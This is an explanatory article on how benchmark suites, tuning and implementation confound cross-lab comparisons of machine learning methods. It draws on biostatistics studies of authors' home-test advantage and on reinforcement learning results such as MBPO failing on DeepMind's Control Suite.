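# Benchmark choice as a hidden confound when comparing methods from different labs

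## What can differ between two labs' comparisons besides the method?

Machine learning researchers judge a new method mostly by running it and an existing method, the baseline, on a collection of test tasks and comparing their scores. When the two methods come from different labs, other things often differ too. The labs may have used different tasks, put different amounts of effort into adjusting settings, and written different code, and any of these can raise or lower a score even if the method is the same. Much of the evidence on the size of these effects comes from reinforcement learning.

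### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program called the agent acts inside an environment, which is usually another program, such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation (such as a screen image or the angles of the robot's joints) and a number called the reward. An episode is one attempt from a starting state to an end, such as losing the last life in a game, and its score is the sum of its rewards. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each situation. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

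A method is more general than an agent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to a single laboratory rat and the algorithm that produces it to the rat's species. Two agents from the same algorithm can behave quite differently because each starts from random numbers, such as the initial weights of its neural network, and many environments are also partly random. A complete course of learning is called a training run, and the number that fixes its randomness is its seed. Patterson and colleagues trained many agents on a small navigation task with DQN, a well-known method that learns to estimate the value of each action. About one run in twenty went very badly, so a researcher who made only ten runs would have had roughly a 60% chance of seeing no failures.

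Most methods also have hyperparameters, settings that a person chooses before training. A typical one is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights. Recent algorithms have dozens of these settings. A score therefore depends on the settings, the tasks and the particular few runs, as well as the method.

### Three benchmark suites

A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of tasks with scoring rules, which researchers use to compare methods. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) point out in *Can we hop in general?* that researchers who test on Atari games don't necessarily want a program that plays Atari well, but hope that a method that succeeds there will also succeed on a wider class of problems. Voelcker et al. argue that researchers seldom justify their choice of suite or check whether that hope holds.

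*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the oldest of the three suites that recur in this literature. It gave learning programs access to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The group, mostly at the University of Alberta, wanted tasks that were varied, interesting and made by an independent party, to keep out experimenter's bias. Commercial games met that last condition because their designers had no learning method to promote. To guard against tuning to the test, the group also proposed adjusting a method on a few games and then evaluating it on games not used for tuning. They adjusted their own methods on five games and tested them on 50 others. DISCO, a method that tries to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five and far worse on the rest.

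OpenAI released its Gym toolkit in 2016. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) describe a broad collection of tasks that included the Atari games, but the toolkit's lasting contribution to benchmarking was a set of simulated robots that must learn to move in the MuJoCo physics engine. They anticipated part of the present problem, writing that results from before and after a change to an environment are incomparable, and promised a new version number with every change. They also warned that reinforcement learning has no hidden test set, which leaves room for a method to "overfit" the tasks through parameter tuning.

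Two years later DeepMind published its own robot tasks on the same engine. In *DeepMind Control Suite*, Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) called Gym's tasks the de facto benchmark for continuous control, the kind of problem in which actions are quantities such as joint torques. They remade nearly all of Gym's robots, added many more, and scored every task by the same rule. Each step earns between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so scores on almost every task run from 0 to 1,000. Since people cannot play-test such tasks, the designers ran learning agents on them and revised each task until the physics was stable and at least one agent solved it. This check is sensible, but it also means that the suite was shaped by what the methods of the day, some of them DeepMind's own, could do. OpenAI and DeepMind both develop learning methods, so their suites lack the independence that Bellemare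 and colleagues looked for in commercial games.

### Putting scores on one scale

Raw scores from different games cannot be averaged sensibly, because one game may count in tens and another in thousands. Researchers therefore rescale them:

*normalized score = (agent's score − random policy's score) / (reference policy's score − random policy's score)*

On the normalized scale, random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1. If random play earns 200 points and a human earns 1,200, an agent with 700 points scores 500/1,000, or 0.5.

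A normalized score depends heavily on the reference used to calculate it. In the game H.E.R.O., Bellemare and colleagues recorded 712 points for random play, 6,087 for a human beginner and 6,459 for their learning method BASS. With random play set to 0 and the beginner to 1, BASS scores 1.07. In Seaquest the figures were 108, 156 and 665, which gives 11.6, a much higher score because the beginner barely beat random play. In Boxing the beginner did worse than random play, so earning more points would lower the normalized score. Later work on Atari usually takes an average human as the reference, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, but other studies use different references. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) assigns a 1 to whatever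 policy produced the data from which its agents learned, so the same normalized score in two papers need not describe equally good play.

Labs then combine the normalized scores into one number, which a few extreme values can distort. Take eight scores: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 12.1. Their mean is 1.9, although seven of the eight are well below that. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest, here 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, to give 0.45. Agarwal and colleagues recommended it over the mean because extreme scores affect it less. They also preferred it to the median, because a method can score zero on nearly half of the tasks without changing the median. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) compares three methods on Atari by their IQMs of 0.72, 0.84 and 0.96, on the grounds that a few easy games, such as Breakout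 and Boxing, would inflate the mean. Patterson and colleagues object that on a single task the discarded scores may include the rare disasters that a user would want to know about, and they consider the IQM most useful across collections of tasks.

Researchers use Kendall's tau to compare whole rankings. With no ties, tau is the number of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Suppose four methods rank W, X, Y, Z on one suite and X, W, Z, Y on another. The rankings agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two (W with X, Y with Z), so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

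### What goes into a reported score

A reported score can be written as a function of everything that produced it:

*score = f(method, suite, tuning, implementation) + chance*

Tuning is the search for good hyperparameters. It is usually measured by the tuning budget, the number of settings someone tried for a method before reporting its score. Implementation covers choices in the code that a method's description omits or treats as minor. Chance is the effect of random seeds on the score.

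To find out whether method 1 is better than method 2, a reader needs the difference between *f(method 1, s, t, i)* and *f(method 2, s, t, i)*, where the suite *s*, the tuning *t* and the implementation *i* are the same for both. Comparing one lab's published number with another's instead gives *f(method 1, s₁, t₁, i₁)* minus *f(method 2, s₂, t₂, i₂)*, plus random variation from both results. The method, suite, tuning and implementation all differ between the two terms, and the difference alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

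Each of the other three is then a confound, meaning something that varies along with the method and could explain the difference in scores. The same problem arises in medicine when one clinic tests its drug on young patients and another tests a rival drug on old ones. If the young patients recover faster, the cause could be the drug or their age.

Labs that share a benchmark suite can still use it differently. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, reviewed how researchers had been using the Atari games. Some labs ended a training episode when the agent lost a life, others only when the game was over. Some chose hyperparameters on a few games, as the suite's makers had proposed, while others used the entire suite or tuned separately for each game. Some measured training in frames and others in episodes, which favors methods that are already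 ahead, because in many games better players survive longer and so get more practice per episode. Labs also summarized their results differently and added randomness to the games in different ways. Machado and colleagues thought each difference might be harmless in isolation, but found that researchers often ignored them when comparing results, partly because rerunning another lab's method on dozens of games takes far more computation than copying a number from a paper.

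Omi and colleagues note that authors sometimes copy results from one paper to another even when the environment versions differ. They write that when such factors vary between studies, it becomes hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the algorithm or from the comparison setup.

### Two labs, two wins

A small invented example shows how far this can go. Lab A developed method A on suite A, and lab B developed method B on suite B. The suite on which a method's authors developed and tuned it is the method's home suite. Suppose that the true average scores, with chance out of the picture, are these:

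| | Method A | Method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | 80 | 65 | +15 |
| Suite B | 50 | 65 | −15 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 0 |

Each lab runs both methods, but only on its own benchmark suite. Lab A reports that method A wins by 15 points, lab B reports that method B wins by 15 points, and both reports are accurate. The average difference between the methods across the two suites is zero, but the interaction, the amount by which that difference changes from one suite to the other, is 15 − (−15) = 30 points.

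With two suites, the difference a lab measures is the average difference plus or minus half the interaction, which is 0 + 15 for lab A and 0 − 15 for lab B. A lab with only one suite sees the total and cannot separate the two parts. Both labs can find their own method better whenever half the interaction is larger than the average difference, even if the methods are not equally good. For example, if method A were better by 10 points on average and the interaction were still 30, lab A would report a 25-point win for method A, and lab B would report a 5-point win for method B.

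A reader who skips the baselines and compares the two home scores, 80 for method A and 65 for method B, also finds a gap of 15 points. This gap is entirely due to suite A being easier, with an average score of 72.5 against 57.5 on suite B.

The table also doesn't show why the interaction exists. Method A may really suit the tasks in suite A, but uneven tuning could produce the same four numbers. Suppose both methods can reach 80 on suite A and 65 on suite B after careful tuning, but each lab tunes only its own method and the other scores 15 points lower as a result. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that varies tuning and suite separately.

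### Chance, unequal treatment and limited scope

People who distrust a benchmark result may have any of three complaints in mind, and the complaints call for different evidence.

One difference is chance variation, since the result might have gone the other way with other random seeds. Agarwal and colleagues found that three to ten runs per task were common in the field. They trained each of five methods 100 times on Atari 100k, a version of the Atari benchmark that allows only two to three hours of play per game. Even when they compared one method with itself, using two separate sets of 100 runs, the median scores could differ by 20%. They also concluded that a published ranking of the method OTR above the method DER may well be backwards. More runs would fix this problem, at least in principle.

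If a comparison treats methods unequally, extra runs only measure the wrong difference more precisely. For example, CURL's reported score was higher than DER's, but CURL's scoring procedure involved taking a maximum over evaluations, while the usual practice is to average performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, its results were far above those reported for CURL. Tuning can also be unequal. In a demonstration by Patterson and colleagues, a simple learner seemed much better than DQN at landing a simulated spacecraft, but DQN was using settings from another task. Retuning DQN improved its performance greatly, and the simple learner no longer seemed much better.

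Unequal treatment may often be the larger of the two faults. Omi and colleagues trained more than 160,000 policies on fixed sets of recorded data and found that scores varied more with the hyperparameters than with the seed in 92% of the combinations of method and dataset they examined. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so the danger is mainly in comparisons where one method was barely tuned. The two faults can also make each other worse. Patterson and colleagues point out that if a lab tries 100 equally good settings and reports the best average, luck alone will raise that number, and will raise it more for a lab that tries more settings.

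A comparison can use plenty of runs and treat every method fairly, yet produce a result that holds only on some tasks. Omi and colleagues gave each method up to about 200 hyperparameter trials per dataset, and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) came last of ten on continuous control. On Atari it came third of five, ahead of BCQ and Decision Transformer, which had both beaten it on continuous control. Suspecting a bug in their own code, they ran the original CQL implementation on the continuous control datasets and got comparable scores, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. The claim that CQL outscored BCQ is therefore true only if it specifies those Atari datasets. Voelcker and colleagues found a ranking that changed even between Gym's and the Control Suite's versions of the same one-legged robot.

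## Do new methods look better in their authors' own tests?

In the invented example of labs A and B, each method won on its own authors' benchmark suite. To find out whether this happens with real methods, researchers have compared the results a method's authors reported with those other people found later. The direct measurements come mostly from biostatistics, and the three main studies are not fully independent because they share an author, Anne-Laure Boulesteix of LMU Munich. Machine learning has one closely similar study, and reinforcement learning has only indirect evidence.

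### How often authors report a win

Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, surveyed research on supervised classification, in which a program learns from labeled examples to sort new cases into categories. In seven journals of bioinformatics, statistics and machine learning, they found 55 articles from 2010 to 2012 that compared at least two methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none reported that its new method did worse than existing ones. Roughly a third reported that the new method was more accurate in general. The rest described it as about equally accurate, often with some other advantage such as speed. Among the 12 articles that only compared existing methods, five named no clear winner.

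This record doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, because researchers usually drop failed ideas before writing them up, and in a field that makes progress, newer methods should be better on average. A fairer test is a neutral comparison, run by people who developed none of the methods compared. Boulesteix and colleagues set three conditions for it: the comparison is the main purpose of the article, the authors are reasonably neutral, and they choose the methods, data sets and criteria rationally. A researcher who published one of the competing methods six months earlier would probably fail the second condition.

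### Following the same methods into later papers

In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (2021), Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues studied methods for preprocessing DNA methylation data. The data come from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 sites in the genome, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to clean up its raw readings. Buchka and colleagues extracted 19 pairs of methods from 27 papers, each pair consisting of an older and a newer method. For each pair, they had the paper that introduced the newer method and at least one later paper comparing the same two methods, written by researchers who had developed neither.

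In the papers that introduced the newer method, it won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%). In later papers, it won 49.5 of 77 (64.3%), counting a tie as half a win.

If newer methods won so often in the papers that introduced them only because they were better, they should have won about as often against the same opponents later. They won less often, but still more than half the time, so they were probably somewhat better on average, though not by as much as those papers suggested.

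Many of the papers ran several smaller tests, each covering a different aspect of the methods. When Buchka and colleagues counted these tests separately, which raised the number of pairs to 28, the newer method won 83.2% of 164 tests in the papers that introduced it and 61.2% of 667 tests in later papers. Authors therefore do report some tests that their method loses, even though it nearly always comes out ahead overall.

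Buchka and colleagues call their study illustrative, and they did not search the literature systematically or assess the quality of the papers. The person who extracted the results knew which papers introduced a method, expected the new methods to do better in those papers, and sometimes had to interpret ambiguous graphs. A narrow win counted as much as a large one, and different papers ran the same method with different preprocessing. Because the comparisons overlap in both methods and papers, the team could not calculate confidence intervals. The gap of 30 percentage points is therefore better evidence that authors have an advantage than of how large that advantage is.

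Some of the later papers counted as "neutral" also introduced a third method, which the stricter 2013 definition would not allow. Boulesteix and colleagues had warned that researchers introducing a new method may give competing methods too little attention and so underestimate them. If newer methods are harder to run well without practice, part of the drop from 94.7% to 64.3% comes from weak testing in the later papers.

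### Swapping two teams' tests

The paper that introduces a method and a later paper that tests it differ in authors, data and settings all at once. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tried to find out which of these differences matter. They took four methods, two for each of two tasks, and reproduced each paper's results with the code its authors had published. They then tested each method under the study design of the other paper on the same task, using that paper's data sets, competing methods and criteria for success.

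One of the tasks was to sort cancer patients into subtypes from three kinds of molecular measurement. A common check on such a grouping is whether survival time differs between the groups. The paper introducing PINSPlus, the first method, compared it with three competitors on 34 data sets, one for each cancer type or combination of types. PINSPlus found groups with significantly different survival in 25 data sets, while the best competitor did so in 12. The paper introducing NEMO, the second method, used ten data sets and nine competitors, seven of which Nießl and colleagues could run. The NEMO paper also checked whether the groups differed in clinical variables such as the spread of the tumor. NEMO found significant survival differences in more data sets than any of the seven.

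On PINSPlus's design, NEMO found significant differences in 16 of the 34 data sets, fewer than PINSPlus but more than any of the three original competitors. PINSPlus did much worse on NEMO's design. It was among the three worst methods by number of data sets with a significant survival difference. On the number of data sets with at least one clinical difference, it beat only its own predecessor, PINS.

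Nießl and colleagues then tried all eight combinations of the two teams' data sets, competitors and criteria. On the survival criteria, PINSPlus always came first with its own data sets and near the bottom with NEMO's. This is surprising because all ten of NEMO's cancer types were also among PINSPlus's 34, and PINSPlus had found significant differences in nine of them. The main difference seems to be how the two teams had prepared the data. For colon cancer, for instance, both had 220 patients, but the NEMO team kept 5,000 methylation measurements per patient and the PINSPlus team kept about 375,000.

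The other task was to find genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples, and both papers relied on simulated data for it. SFMEB ranked first in 13 of the 15 settings its authors chose, but it did worse than every competitor in 17 of the 24 settings from the paper on MBCdeg, the rival method. MBCdeg did worse than every competitor in 10 of SFMEB's 15 settings. Again, the choice of data mattered most, and changing the competitors made little difference.

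So three of the four methods did worse outside their authors' own tests. Four methods are far too few to estimate how common this is, and Nießl and colleagues had to choose settings for software they hadn't written, which may have held some methods back. They also selected from the few papers whose published code still ran. Authors who publish working code may be more careful than most, though nobody has checked whether they are. If so, this sample would understate the problem.

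NEMO was the exception. Its authors took their study design from a benchmark they had published earlier and had intended to be neutral, so they had less freedom to fit the tests to the new method.

### Why authors have an advantage, and when it is bias

A method's authors can get better results than other people do for several reasons. One way to tell which of these are bias is to imagine a competent outsider repeating the comparison on new tasks of the same kind. If the new method's lead would shrink on average, the original comparison was biased in its favor.

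Selective reporting is bias by this standard. Authors may leave out data sets or criteria on which their method did badly, or try several variants and report the best, whose lead will be partly luck. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed published results from 14 small combat scenarios in the game StarCraft II. Over the full set, a method called QMIX was clearly better than an older one, VDN, but the difference disappeared with a plausible selection of six scenarios, two each of easy, medium and hard.

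Selection also occurs when every author is honest. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that independently try the same idea, which doesn't work. Eight get poor results and publish nothing. One gets a good result by chance, another adjusts the method until it fits the test data, and both publish, so readers see only favorable results.

Unequal care in debugging is also a source of bias. Authors look for a bug when their new method gives a strangely poor result, but they may accept such a result from a competing method. An outsider who fixed a bug in the competing method would then find a smaller lead for the new one. Errors can also hurt the new method. The software that SFMEB's authors used sometimes reported 1 minus the correct score, which made competing methods look better than they were. After Nießl and colleagues corrected this error, SFMEB's lead on its home design grew.

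Skill is harder to classify. Authors know which settings suit their method, so the score they report for it may be quite accurate for an expert user. The comparison is still biased if they run the baseline as a beginner would, and unequal tuning is the most familiar form of this bias. An outsider who runs the new method as a beginner makes the opposite error, so a later, lower score is not necessarily the correct one. Which score is more useful depends on who will use the method.

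Finally, authors may have built their method for a particular kind of problem and tested it on that kind. The method's lead would then hold on new tasks of the same kind, so this isn't bias. For example, NEMO can handle patients with missing measurements, but PINSPlus can't. NEMO's lead in its original paper was largest on incomplete data, which Nießl and colleagues had to leave out of the swap. Such a result misleads readers only if the authors claim that their method is better in general.

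The measurements so far don't separate these causes well. The data sets had a large effect in the swap experiment, but that could be because authors picked favorable data or because they worked on the data they cared about. Nießl and colleagues did not assume that any of the four teams had optimized its tests, though they couldn't rule it out.

### The closest evidence in machine learning

Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021), in *Tabular Data*, ran something close to a swap experiment. They studied prediction from tables of data, where the usual baseline is XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Several groups had claimed to beat such programs with deep neural networks, but each had used different data sets. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon tested four of these networks and XGBoost on 11 data sets, using the same hyperparameter search for every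 method. Nine of the data sets came from the papers that introduced TabNet, DNF-Net and NODE, three of the four networks, with three data sets from each paper. None of these papers had used the other two.

On eight of the nine home data sets, the home network had the lowest error of the four networks. If the networks were equally good and home made no difference, we would expect about two home wins out of nine. The home network also beat XGBoost on six of the nine, which suggests that the original claims were mostly accurate for the home data sets. The networks did much worse outside their home data sets, with errors averaging between 10% and 15% above the best result on each data set, compared with about 3% for XGBoost. On the two new data sets, XGBoost beat all four networks.

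The networks' results on their home data sets matched the published ones, so faulty re-implementation is an unlikely explanation. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon suggest that the original authors chose data sets on which their networks worked well, or tuned the networks more thoroughly on those data sets. The equal search makes the tuning explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because each search started from the settings in the original paper. There are also only nine data sets, and on one of them (Higgs Boson) TabNet's lead over NODE was well within the margin of error.

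Some methods can still be better than others overall, even if methods tend to look better in their authors' own tests. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (2024) compared 32 methods on more than 300 data sets. Rankings varied across data sets, but most of the top performers came from a small group of methods.

In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on how machine learning researchers evaluate methods. In metric learning, where a network learns to place similar items close together, three groups re-ran published methods with the same network architecture and the same amount of computation for tuning. The differences between the top methods became marginal at best. Liao and colleagues describe very similar results in several other areas, including domain generalization, where a model has to work on data from a source it never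 saw in training.

These re-runs show that gains can shrink when all methods get equal treatment. They don't measure the authors' advantage, because they don't compare how a method ranks in its authors' tests with how it ranks in other people's. The review also doesn't show how common the problem is, because it covers papers that analyze evaluation, and many of their authors were looking for flaws. It does include evidence against one suspected cause, overfitting to reused test data. Researchers have reused the same test data for a decade or more on popular classification benchmarks such as ImageNet, yet studies with fresh test data found little or no overfitting.

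### Reinforcement learning

Nobody appears to have measured the authors' advantage in reinforcement learning. Measuring it would require either a count like Buchka and colleagues', covering the same pairs of methods in introducing papers and in later ones, or an experiment that runs each method on the benchmark suites used to introduce it and its rivals.

A few cases look like the pattern Buchka and colleagues found. QMIX trains a team of agents by combining their separate estimates of how good each action is, and researchers have published many variants of it. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) notes that two of these variants, QPLEX and DOP, beat QMIX in the papers that introduced them but lost to it in a paper by another group. When Hu and colleagues tuned every method with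 the same search, QMIX won an average of 94.9% of battles in the harder StarCraft scenarios and QPLEX won 92.5%. With five training runs per method, that gap is too small to show that QMIX is better, but the result doesn't support the claim that QPLEX is better. Hu and colleagues also had a stake in the comparison because they introduced a method of their own, although it scored only 84.0%.

Gorsane and colleagues collected results from 75 papers on cooperating agents and found widely different scores for QMIX on the same scenarios. Differences in software version and training time explained only part of the spread. The team did not sort the scores by whether a paper's authors were testing their own method or a rival's, so they did not measure how much of an advantage methods have in their authors' own tests.

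The remaining evidence is about baselines that do better than papers on newer methods reported. Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024), in *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL through Standardised Baselines*, examined work on teams of agents that learn from recorded data. They trained their own versions of simple baselines on the data sets from earlier papers, and matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47. This comparison is not neutral, because they counted the better of their baselines on each data set and were arguing that baselines deserve more respect. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) similarly reports that, on Atari 100k, an older baseline performed much better than many recent algorithms whose authors had claimed to improve on it, including some built directly on it.

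## Can two labs' versions of the same task give opposite results?

Researchers can study the effect of the benchmark suite by moving a method from one lab's suite to another's without changing its code or settings. If the method beats a baseline on the first suite but loses to it on the second, the change of suite must be responsible, either alone or together with settings that suited only the first. Simulated robots are convenient for this experiment because Gym and the Control Suite share a physics engine and many robots.

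### Two versions of a one-legged robot

The Hopper is a two-dimensional robot with a single leg, and its usual task is to hop forward without falling over. In Gym it has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, joined by three hinges that the agent controls. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, which documents the current version of the task, gives this reward for each step:

*reward = 1 for staying upright + forward speed − a small penalty for large motor commands*

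The robot starts upright. The episode ends if the torso sinks below 0.7 meters or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Otherwise it lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time.

DeepMind's Hopper has an extra joint in its torso, so the agent controls four joints. Tassa and colleagues start it in a random configuration and reward it for torso height and forward speed, on their suite's usual scale of 0 to 1 per step. A fall doesn't end the episode.

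| | Gym | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Joints the agent controls | 3 | 4 |
| Starting position | Upright | Random |
| Reward per step | 1 for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a small penalty | Between 0 and 1, for height and forward speed |
| After a fall | The episode ends | The episode continues to step 1,000 |

These differences matter most at the start of learning. In Gym, an agent that stays up for 40 steps instead of 30 earns about ten more points, so even clumsy attempts produce useful feedback. Standing still for a whole episode earns about 1,000 points. To reach the documented threshold of 3,800, the robot must also average about 2.8 meters per second.

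An agent early in training gets much less guidance on the Control Suite. Its robot falls over and then earns no reward for the rest of the episode unless it happens to get up again. Voelcker and colleagues therefore describe the Control Suite's reward as effectively sparser, although both versions seem to set the same task.

### The same methods on both robots

Voelcker and colleagues found that the ranking of three methods changed between these two robots. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is model-free, meaning it learns directly from its experience in the environment. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) and Aligned Latent Models (ALM) also learn to predict how the environment will respond to an action. All three were introduced with results on Gym's version of the robot, so none had the advantage of having been introduced on the Control Suite's version.

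Voelcker and colleagues ran every method with 30 seeds, using the settings from the original papers or the standard code. On Gym, MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC. On the Control Suite, neither earned any reward, and moderate tuning did not help. SAC also did poorly there, but it learned something. With so many runs, chance is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

The most obvious possible cause is the rule that ends an episode after a fall. To test this, the team created a third version, Gym's Hopper without early endings. MBPO did poorly on it, while SAC and ALM scored about as well as before. The rule may explain part of MBPO's poor performance on the Control Suite, but it can't explain ALM's.

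The study covers only one robot and moves methods only from Gym to the Control Suite. Voelcker and colleagues did not run TD-MPC2, a model-based method that does well on the Control Suite's Hopper, because getting its code to work on Gym might have required substantial changes. Code has to explicitly handle episodes that end early, and people who develop a method on a suite without such episodes don't need to write that part.

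### Skills that became poses

Voelcker and colleagues also tested a fourth method, DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which learns without any reward from the task. DIAYN trains a set of behaviors, called skills, and a second network, the discriminator, which predicts from the robot's state which skill is running. The agent earns reward when the prediction is right, so it learns behaviors that are easy to tell apart. In the original experiments on Gym, the Hopper learned a variety of dynamic movements.

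Voelcker and colleagues showed eight of the 20 skills that DIAYN learned in one run with the Control Suite's Hopper. In almost all of them, the robot moved into a pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and then held it. The poses were mostly distinct, so DIAYN had succeeded by its own measure. In Gym, the episode would have ended as soon as the robot toppled into such a pose.

This evidence is weaker than the scores for the other methods because it consists of pictures from a single run of the team's own version of DIAYN. The explanation is still convincing, since static poses are the easiest thing for a discriminator to recognize and Gym's rule about falling had excluded most of them. Part of the method's apparent success therefore came from the environment.

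### How a method learns from synthetic experience

MBPO and ALM both follow a scheme called Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1991. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and stores each transition, meaning the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. A neural network, the model, learns from the stored transitions to predict the reward and the next state.
3. The program returns to stored states, lets the current policy choose new actions there, and uses the model to predict what would have happened. These predictions are synthetic transitions.
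4. The policy trains on the synthetic transitions, usually mixed with real ones.

Real experience can be slow or expensive to collect, while a trained model produces synthetic experience easily. But the policy may also learn from the model's mistakes. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), in which Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced MBPO, presents the design of such methods as a trade-off between the ease of generating data and the model's errors.

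MBPO adds the Dyna scheme to SAC. SAC trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate how much total reward will follow an action. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. In a typical setup, MBPO generates 400 synthetic transitions for every real step, and 95% of each training batch is synthetic. Without the synthetic data, MBPO is SAC, so comparing the two shows the effect of adding that data.

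### From one robot to 21 tasks

In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) made this comparison on six Gym tasks and fifteen Control Suite tasks, with six seeds per task and the same settings throughout. They wrote a faster version of MBPO and checked that it performed as well as the original on Gym.

MBPO consistently beat SAC on the six Gym tasks but usually did worse on the Control Suite. The paper's conclusion states that synthetic data hurt on all fifteen tasks, but its results section describes MBPO as sometimes learning as efficiently as SAC, so the abstract's "most" is the safer summary. The reversal was mild for the walker robot, which MBPO learned to control in both suites, though it was ahead of SAC only in Gym. A lab that tested only on the walker would have missed the worst failures.

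On six of the fifteen tasks, MBPO never improved on a random policy: standing and hopping with Hopper, standing and walking with a humanoid robot, and walking and running with a four-legged one. In a follow-up, the same researchers count seven complete failures among the same fifteen tasks. The seventh appears to be humanoid running, which looks like a borderline case that they later reclassified, and it makes little difference to the argument.

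Several results point to the synthetic data as the cause. ALM builds on a different base algorithm from MBPO, yet on the same six tasks it learned nothing with synthetic data and did well without it. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also varied the share of synthetic data in MBPO's training on two of the tasks, Hopper stand and humanoid stand. Higher shares led to lower scores, and on the humanoid task even a very small share severely hurt performance. This experiment is especially useful because it varies the data within MBPO, so it doesn't depend on how much training SAC received, which the paper reports inconsistently. A table of settings lists 20 updates per real step for both methods, but a passage in the text lists only one for SAC.

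Poor tuning was another possible explanation. On the same two tasks, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried 174 variations of the model's settings, such as its size and learning rate, in 441 training runs. None performed consistently well. The highest score in the main Hopper search was 93, in a single run whose performance then collapsed, while SAC averaged 300 after the same amount of experience. That search used three seeds per variation, and the remaining runs used only one. All the runs were fairly short, but a simple fix would probably have shown up.

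No single difference between the two suites explained the results either. MBPO coped with the Control Suite's walker even though episodes there don't end after a fall. The Control Suite's humanoid and Hopper have looser joints than Gym's, but the walker's joints have the same damping in both suites. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also mention that the suites calculate motion with different numerical methods and time steps. They suspected that several of these factors work together but did not try to separate them.

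Finally, they replaced MBPO's learned model with the simulator, so that every synthetic transition was correct. MBPO then made progress on tasks where it had previously learned nothing, but it still did not consistently beat SAC on four of the six tasks in this test. They also tried periodically resetting the networks, a known remedy for networks that lose their ability to learn. This raised MBPO well above ordinary SAC on both four-legged tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better still. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that the gap was fundamental and that modern techniques could not close it.

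MBPO was six years old by then and had about a thousand citations. The Control Suite had been available for more than a year when Janner and colleagues introduced the method, yet Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two earlier studies that had tested MBPO on it. Computing time may be one reason, since they estimated that their comparison on the six failing tasks would have taken over 100 days on one graphics processor with the original code, against about four with theirs. Other researchers had reproduced MBPO's results, but repeating an experiment on the same suite cannot reveal failures on a different one.

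### Tracing the failure to the model's targets

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil revised their view in a follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2026). They compared a task on which MBPO works, Gym's walker, with one on which it fails, standing with the Control Suite's humanoid. A failing policy collects poor data, so a bad model could be either a cause of the failure or a result of it. To tell which, they trained SAC on both tasks and fed a successful SAC agent's experience to MBPO's model bit by bit, as if MBPO had collected it. Any problem that remained had to come from the way the model learned.

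They found two problems. The first is a mismatch of scale. MBPO's model predicts the change in the robot's state and the reward as one list of numbers, and it is trained to reduce the error over the whole list. If the state numbers are much larger than the reward, errors in the reward hardly affect the total. As an invented example, suppose that errors are squared and added up, and that the state targets typically vary by 10 and the rewards by 0.1. Being wrong by 1 on the state adds 1² = 1 to the total error, while missing the reward entirely adds only 0.1² = 0.01. The network can then reduce its total error much more by refining its state predictions than by learning the reward.

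Control Suite rewards never exceed 1 per step, whereas Gym rewards have no such limit and a good Hopper policy earns almost 4 per step. This difference probably helps explain why the problem didn't appear in Gym. MBPO rescales its model's inputs but not the targets the model is trained to predict.

On the humanoid task, the model's errors spread to the critic and then to the actor. The model predicted rewards close to zero, even for transitions with clearly positive rewards. Because most of the critic's training data was synthetic, these predictions far outnumbered the accurate rewards from real experience, and the critic learned to predict almost no reward for anything. In some of the 2025 experiments, its estimates fell to around −100 million on tasks where scores cannot be negative. Such a critic gives the actor no useful basis for choosing between actions, so the policy stayed close to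 random. The policy then collected less varied experience, so the model had little chance to improve.

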